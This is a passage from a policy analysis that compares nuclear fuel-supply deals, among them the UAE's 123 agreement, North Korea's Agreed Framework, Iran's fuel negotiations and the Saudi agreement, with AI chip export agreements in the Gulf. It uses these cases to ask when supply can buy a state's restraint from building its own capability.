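AI suppliers could avoid this mistake more easily than nuclear exporters could. Miller remarks that no researcher can assign reactors to countries at random, but a provider with too few chips to serve every willing state at once could admit them in random order. Researchers could then compare the states already admitted with those still waiting to see whether access changed their spending on chips or on training their own models. They would learn little about the most capable states, because there are too few of them to compare and no supplier would use a lottery to decide when to admit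 China.

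## Individual deals that traded supply for restraint

Most of the agreements in these statistics required little of the recipient beyond safeguards. In a few deals, a supplier offered a state something specific in return for giving up enrichment or stopping an existing programme. These deals are too few to measure an average effect, but they help explain why some states accepted an exchange that others refused.

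### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2008 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it wanted nuclear power and would import its fuel. It then made its promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel binding in an agreement with the United States, which took effect in December 2009. American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel without such an agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. If the UAE built an enrichment plant, the United States could end its co-operation and demand back what it had supplied.

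The UAE mainly gained permission to buy. In the same month it ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. Their design included American technology, so the sale needed Washington's consent. In 2012 the UAE signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six companies, including American, British, French and Russian firms, which made it hard for any one government to cut off the fuel. The last of the four reactors began commercial operation in 2024, and together they produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

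The IAEA checks whether the UAE is keeping its promise. The UAE has safeguards on all its nuclear material and accepted the Additional Protocol as a condition of American exports. There is no public evidence that it has broken the promise.

The UAE gave up little by making this promise, though. It had no enrichment plant, and its four reactors use only around one percent of the world's enrichment, too little to justify building one. Nikitin and colleagues note that high costs alone had already deterred many states from enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE also depended on the United States for weapons and for protection against Iran. It would probably have stayed out of enrichment for many years anyway, but the agreement made it harder for a later government to change course.

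Under a minute attached to the agreement, the UAE's terms must also be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. The clause mattered little until 2026, when the United States offered Saudi Arabia a route to enrichment.

### North Korea

By 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, a plant to separate it, and two larger reactors under construction. The IAEA suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the United States had considered bombing the site. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze all these facilities and promised to dismantle them later.

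In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Such reactors are less convenient for making bomb material, and North Korea would have had to import their fuel. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised to ease trade restrictions, move towards diplomatic relations and give formal assurances against nuclear attack.

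The oil was the part of this package most like hosted access. North Korea used it up soon after delivery and could not easily run tanks or aircraft on it, and the suppliers could withhold the next shipment.

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. By American estimates, the two unfinished reactors could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 34 bombs by the IAEA's measure. North Korea never finished them, even after the deal collapsed. Judged by the plutonium those reactors never produced, the exchange secured a great deal of restraint.

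The suppliers were late in meeting their commitments. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. The oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The United States eased a few trade restrictions in January 1995 but took no large step to ease them further until 2000.

Meanwhile North Korea was cheating by buying enrichment technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who also sold it to Iran and Libya. The freeze covered only the plutonium plants, but in the Agreed Framework North Korea had also reaffirmed a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment. Inspectors could visit only the frozen plants, so they had little chance of finding centrifuges elsewhere.

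In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about its enrichment programme and reported that it had admitted to having one, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and by the end of December North Korea had expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It then restarted the small reactor, separated plutonium from its stored spent fuel, and tested a bomb in 2006.

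North Korea's secret programme was a real breach, and overlooking it would have invited more. But North Korea was still keeping the plutonium freeze, and stopping the oil took away much of its reason to do so. By punishing a breach on the slower route to a bomb, the United States lost its inspectors at the plutonium programme, which was the faster route. An AI supplier that caught a recipient breaking one part of a promise would face a similar choice. It might do better to slow the service or offer an older model than to cut off access entirely.

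### Iran's experience with foreign fuel

Iran's deals and negotiations for nuclear fuel gave it reasons to distrust suppliers. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent about $1 billion towards Eurodif's enrichment plant in France and took an indirect share of about 10 percent, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled its contracts and stopped paying. When it later asked for its uranium, France refused, and the two countries settled their dispute over the loan only in 1991.

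Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Its officials cite this as proof that foreign supply is unreliable, although Iran was the first to withdraw from the contract. The main lesson for any state considering a minority stake in a foreign enrichment plant or data centre is that a shareholder still needs the host government's permission to take delivery.

Russia was more reliable. It completed the power reactor at Bushehr, which a West German company had abandoned in 1979. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and Iran must send it back after use, so that Iran does not keep the plutonium it contains. The first fuel came in December 2007, after months of delay that Russia blamed on late payments, and the reactor has supplied electricity since 2011.

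The Bushehr agreement did not require Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran continued to do so. US President George W. Bush argued that Iran did not need to enrich because Russia was supplying its fuel. Iran answered that it needed an enrichment plant for the reactors it planned to build later. Reliable supply for one reactor therefore restrained only what Iran did with that reactor's spent fuel.

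The fuel swap proposed in 2009 was meant to fuel a smaller reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes. The United States had supplied the reactor in the 1960s but stopped providing fuel after the revolution, and a later supply from Argentina was running out. France, Russia, the United States and the IAEA proposed that Iran ship out 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about three-quarters of its stock. Russia would enrich the uranium to just under 20 percent and France would make it into fuel. About a year later, Iran would get back roughly 120 kilograms in a form that is hard to use for weapons.

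The two sides could not agree on who should deliver first. Iran would have had to give up most of its uranium a year before it received any fuel, and France, which had withheld the Eurodif uranium, would have made that fuel. Iran asked instead to exchange the uranium and the fuel at the same time, inside Iran. But that would have kept the uranium in the country for another year, and the other governments mainly wanted to remove it.

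In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey brokered a compromise in which Iran would deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey and could reclaim it if the fuel did not arrive. This dealt with the problem of trust, but by then Iran's stock had roughly doubled, so the same deposit would have left it with enough material for a bomb after further enrichment. Iran had also begun enriching to nearly 20 percent in February and intended to continue. The United States and its partners objected, and the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June. An offer to store a fixed number of AI chips abroad would lose its value in the same way if the owner kept buying more during negotiations.

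### The offer of free fuel

The next deal, reached in 2015, allowed Iran to enrich uranium. Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 percent and strict supervision in exchange for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the terms. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He considered the deal too generous, according to an Al Jazeera report carried in Grenada Chronicle's *Mike Waltz* (2026).

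Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stockpile contained about ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235. Reaching 60 percent takes about 98 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, while negotiations were still under way.

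In early 2026 Oman mediated three more rounds of talks, in which the United States offered Iran nuclear fuel in place of enrichment, almost exactly the trade behind the fuel assurances. American officials have given different versions of the terms. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) quotes officials who spoke of "free nuclear fuel forever". According to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*, the envoy Steve Witkoff described ten years without enrichment, during which the United States would pay for the fuel. Iran International reported that the White House press secretary also mentioned sanctions relief and a joint civil programme with American investment, but only if Iran permanently dismantled its enrichment plants. Permanent dismantlement is a much larger demand than a ten-year pause, so either the offer changed during the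 talks or some of these officials described it carelessly.

Iran turned the offer down. Witkoff recalled being told that free fuel was "an assault on our dignity", and concluded that Iran had only ever wanted to enrich. Iran made counter-offers. A few days before the last round, a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would consider sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad, diluting the rest and joining a regional enrichment consortium. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Talks Update* (2026) adds that Iran wanted sanctions relief and recognition of a right to enrich in return for any concession. In Geneva on 26 February, Iran proposed pausing enrichment for several years, then enriching to at most 20 percent with up to 30 groups of advanced centrifuges, without stockpiling enriched uranium gas. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days later.

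*U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) argues that Iran's refusal should not have surprised anyone. Davenport works for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, and calls the attack illegal, but the practical objections hold whatever one thinks of the war. The United States had abandoned the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it, and had joined the bombing in 2025 during talks. Supplying fuel from the United States would have required a 123 agreement, which Congress could block, and Witkoff does not seem to have explained how Washington would guarantee delivery. Davenport also accepts that the Iranian proposal, as presented, was too loose to be an effective barrier to a weapon.

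Iran's refusal of free fuel shows that it was not enriching to save money, but it could have refused because it wanted the means to make a weapon, feared a cut-off in supply or would not accept a lower status than other countries. An offer with several years' fuel delivered in advance would have been a better test, because a government worried only about supply would have found it hard to turn down.

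Iran already had such a reserve for the Tehran reactor, and it raised suspicion. The reactor uses 5 to 7 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year, and Iran had 45.5 kilograms in finished fuel, enough for seven or eight years. Witkoff took this as a sign of weapons work. Davenport points out that the IAEA had tracked the fuel, that Iran had struggled to obtain it in the past, and that Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. Because a state may build up stocks either as a precaution or to cheat, one with hosted access that kept a large stock of spare AI chips for emergencies would also look suspicious.

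In June 2026 the two governments agreed on a preliminary memorandum. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Washington could then have restored the sanctions at any time. By late August the administration had reportedly ruled out returning to that framework, and the White House confirmed that no talks were under way (i24NEWS's *Trump administration rejects return to preliminary Iran deal framework* (2026)).

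In September the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States could supply Iran with nuclear fuel from abroad if it stopped enriching uranium (the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az's *США готовы поставлять Ирану ядерное топливо* (2026), citing Bloomberg). Two weeks later Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, said that American negotiators had earlier offered to sell Iran uranium on terms like the UAE's. The next day Trump denied reports of a new offer of sanctions relief and released funds, writing "I offered them NOTHING" (Reuters' *Trump denies offering Iran sanctions relief, Tehran says ready for talks* (2026)). The offer had changed from free fuel to fuel for sale, and a recipient could hardly tell which official to believe.

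Iran's position also seems to have hardened. Its security chief has repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reported that Iran sent a new proposal in November but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) listed the uranium and inspectors' access among the obstacles. The IAEA has had no access to the main enrichment sites since June 2025, so for now nobody could check an Iranian promise of restraint.

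### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

In July 2026 the United States announced a 30-year nuclear co-operation agreement with Saudi Arabia. The administration called it a "multi-billion-dollar" partnership (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). Saudi Arabia would be able to buy American reactors without having to give up enrichment.

The agreement text sent to Congress includes a path to uranium enrichment of up to 20 percent, possibly with American technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Two side letters remain secret and probably contain more detail. Enrichment first requires a two-year joint study of whether it would make commercial sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), so Saudi Arabia does not yet have permission to enrich.

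The 20 percent limit is generous, because enriching uranium to that level takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, compared with two-thirds for reactor fuel. In March Witkoff had cited the same limit as evidence that Iran was not serious. The cases differ because Iran has a record of secret nuclear work, while Saudi Arabia would enrich in partnership with the United States. But Saudi officials have openly threatened to seek nuclear weapons if Iran gets them.

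The Saudi agreement also provides for weaker inspections than the UAE's. It does not require the Additional Protocol, and the bilateral safeguards that replace it appear to cover only sites where the two countries work together. A secret plant would be built elsewhere, as the North Korean case showed. The administration considers these checks an adequate substitute. Supporters can also reasonably argue that a Saudi programme with Americans working in it is safer than one built by another supplier, but in doing so they concede that the United States could no longer insist on the UAE's terms.

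Trump has added a condition that is not in the agreement's text, that Saudi Arabia must join the Abraham Accords. If he holds to it, Saudi Arabia will have to establish diplomatic relations with Israel in exchange for nuclear supply. Congress had not blocked the agreement by early December, and it was due to take effect that month. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make it hard to carry out.

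South Korea has waited much longer. It is a treaty ally with a large nuclear industry, and it buys its enrichment abroad. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows it to enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20 percent only if Washington agrees. After a summit in October 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

Formal talks on carrying out the summit's agreements began in June 2026, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026). In July, the Korean correspondent 유 (2026) wrote in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* that progress on enrichment and reprocessing was much slower than expected. Nine days later, the Saudi announcement gave South Koreans a new argument. *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (The Korea Times, 2026) complained that South Korea, a loyal ally,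 had fewer rights than Saudi Arabia, a newcomer.

An exception for one recipient therefore gives the others grounds to demand more in return for restraint. South Korea now has a precedent to cite, and the UAE has a contractual right to ask for the same terms. An AI supplier that let one state train larger models should expect all the others to ask for the same permission, especially if it had promised them equal treatment.

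### Microsoft and G42

The best-known AI deal of this kind began with G42, the UAE's leading AI firm, whose links with China had worried American officials. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud. G42 had already said it was selling its Chinese investments and would remove equipment made by China's Huawei. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use, in an agreement whose text does not appear to be public.

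The Biden administration approved Microsoft's deal with G42. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) distinguishes three approaches Washington could take to AI exports: keep the technology within a small circle of allies, spread it widely before China does, or use it to extract concessions. The G42 deal combined the last two. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft gained a partner that could bring American technology to markets where Chinese companies might otherwise establish themselves.

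The arrangement has grown since then. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that the Trump administration had licensed it to ship chips with the computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE, on top of about 21,500 under Biden. Microsoft was using its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so the UAE received, in part, hosted access to models running on its own territory.

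Microsoft says it met strict security conditions to obtain the licences. The government's willingness to issue more suggests that officials were satisfied, but the only public account is Microsoft's. There is no clear public evidence that G42 has broken the 2024 terms.

Those terms did not stop the UAE from developing models. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This does not seem to have broken any promise, because G42 had promised to give up Chinese equipment and investments, not open-weight models. But it shows that a recipient can easily keep using Chinese models after giving up Chinese hardware.

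### The Gulf chip agreements

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The licences eventually granted to Gulf companies were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

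Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Qatar must meet requirements on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers' identities. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, will monitor compliance. The deal is too new to have produced any evidence of compliance or breach.

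These agreements exchange chips for security terms and political alignment, rather than hosted access for a promise not to build. The Qatari announcement mentions no limit on what QAI may train, and QAI's share of the chips would make such a limit hard to enforce. Even if its 100,000 chips were only as fast as the H100, they could perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest training limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, in about ten months.

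The restrictions mostly limit who else may benefit. The United States wants to keep the chips, and computing time on them, away from China, and customer checks serve that purpose. A promise not to pass on hardware is a restraint that matters because the Gulf states have the money and electricity to host a lot of computing. But it leaves the recipient free to become an AI power itself.

Inspectors can check such a promise more easily than a ban on training, because chips stay in known buildings and an operator keeps records of its customers. The two-thirds of Qatar's chips in American-run centres should be the easiest to supervise, since the operators have licences and other business to lose in the United States. The third held by QAI is more like an ordinary sale, and Qatar's government could keep those chips if the relationship broke down.

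Winter-Levy reports that some security officials disliked the idea because a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil or even seize the building. Saudi agents had already obtained secret information from Twitter by infiltrating the company in 2014 and 2015. Hosted access from machines in the United States would avoid the risk of seizure, but Winter-Levy also reports the counter-argument that China could then win customers by building data centres locally.

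### Alternatives, reliability and side payments

The cases differ in what the recipient could do without the deal, how far it could trust the supply, and what else came with the deal. All three mattered in the worked example.

| Deal | Recipient's alternatives | Reliability of supply | Side payments and pressure | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2009 | No enrichment of its own; several fuel sellers | Good so far | Close defence ties with the United States | Kept so far |
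| North Korea, 1994 | An existing plutonium programme | Oil often late, reactors years behind | Promises of trade, recognition and security | Plutonium freeze kept until 2002; secret enrichment |
| Iran, 2015 | Working enrichment plants | The United States left after about two years | Sanctions relief was the main benefit | Kept until a year after the American withdrawal |
| Iran, 2026 | Damaged plants, a stockpile and know-how | No clear guarantee | Sanctions relief, investment, threat of attack | Refused |
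| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Reactors from other suppliers | Not yet tested | Possible recognition of Israel, at Trump's demand | No renunciation of enrichment |
| Gulf chip agreements | Chinese models, but few other sources of the best chips | Depends on American licences | Large Gulf investments in the United States | Security and customer checks; little public evidence |

The UAE had the weakest alternative to importing fuel and promised the most restraint. Saudi Arabia could turn to other reactor sellers, and the United States asked less of it. But a country with poor alternatives may still refuse a deal. American intelligence believed that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme, yet eight months later Iran still refused free fuel. It evidently valued the option of enriching again, or at least the right to, far more than the price of the fuel.

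In AI, the Gulf states' bargaining position depends on whether they want chips or models. In 2024 Winter-Levy judged that China was unlikely to export many advanced chips, because it could not make enough for itself. China did offer models and partnerships, and Saudi Arabia had invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The United States can therefore ask for more in return for chips than for access to a model, since China offers good models for free. This may be the main reason actual deals have been about chips.

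Reliability helps explain why Iran and the UAE responded so differently to similar offers. The 2015 deal's sanctions relief began in January 2016, and the United States withdrew it 28 months later although Iran had not breached the deal. One withdrawal in 28 months implies a yearly risk of about 0.43, well above the 0.24 that the hypothetical recipient in the worked example would accept. A single event is a poor basis for an estimate, but Iranian negotiators had no better record to reassure them. The UAE spread its fuel contracts among companies in several countries, so it did not have to trust the United States nearly as much. India had accepted a single supplier at Tarapur, so it had no such protection when American policy changed.

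Unreliable supply gave North Korea less to lose each year by breaking its deal, because the oil came late and the promised reactors did not arrive. But it might have cheated even with a reliable supplier, since it may have wanted a second route to the bomb from the start.

Every deal here included benefits besides the technology, and in several these probably mattered more. Iran accepted limits in 2015 for the sake of its economy, since it already had fuel for Bushehr. North Korea wanted recognition and security, which a power station could not provide. The UAE's defence ties with the United States would have been reason enough to forgo a plant it did not need. A supplier that offered only a hosted model would omit the benefits these governments cared about most.

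In the Gulf, the largest payments go to the supplier. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Qatar agreed in 2025 to an economic partnership that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more. Such figures usually include spending that would have happened anyway. Still, a customer that pays on this scale has bargaining power of its own, and the United States would find it much harder to make it promise not to build advanced models.
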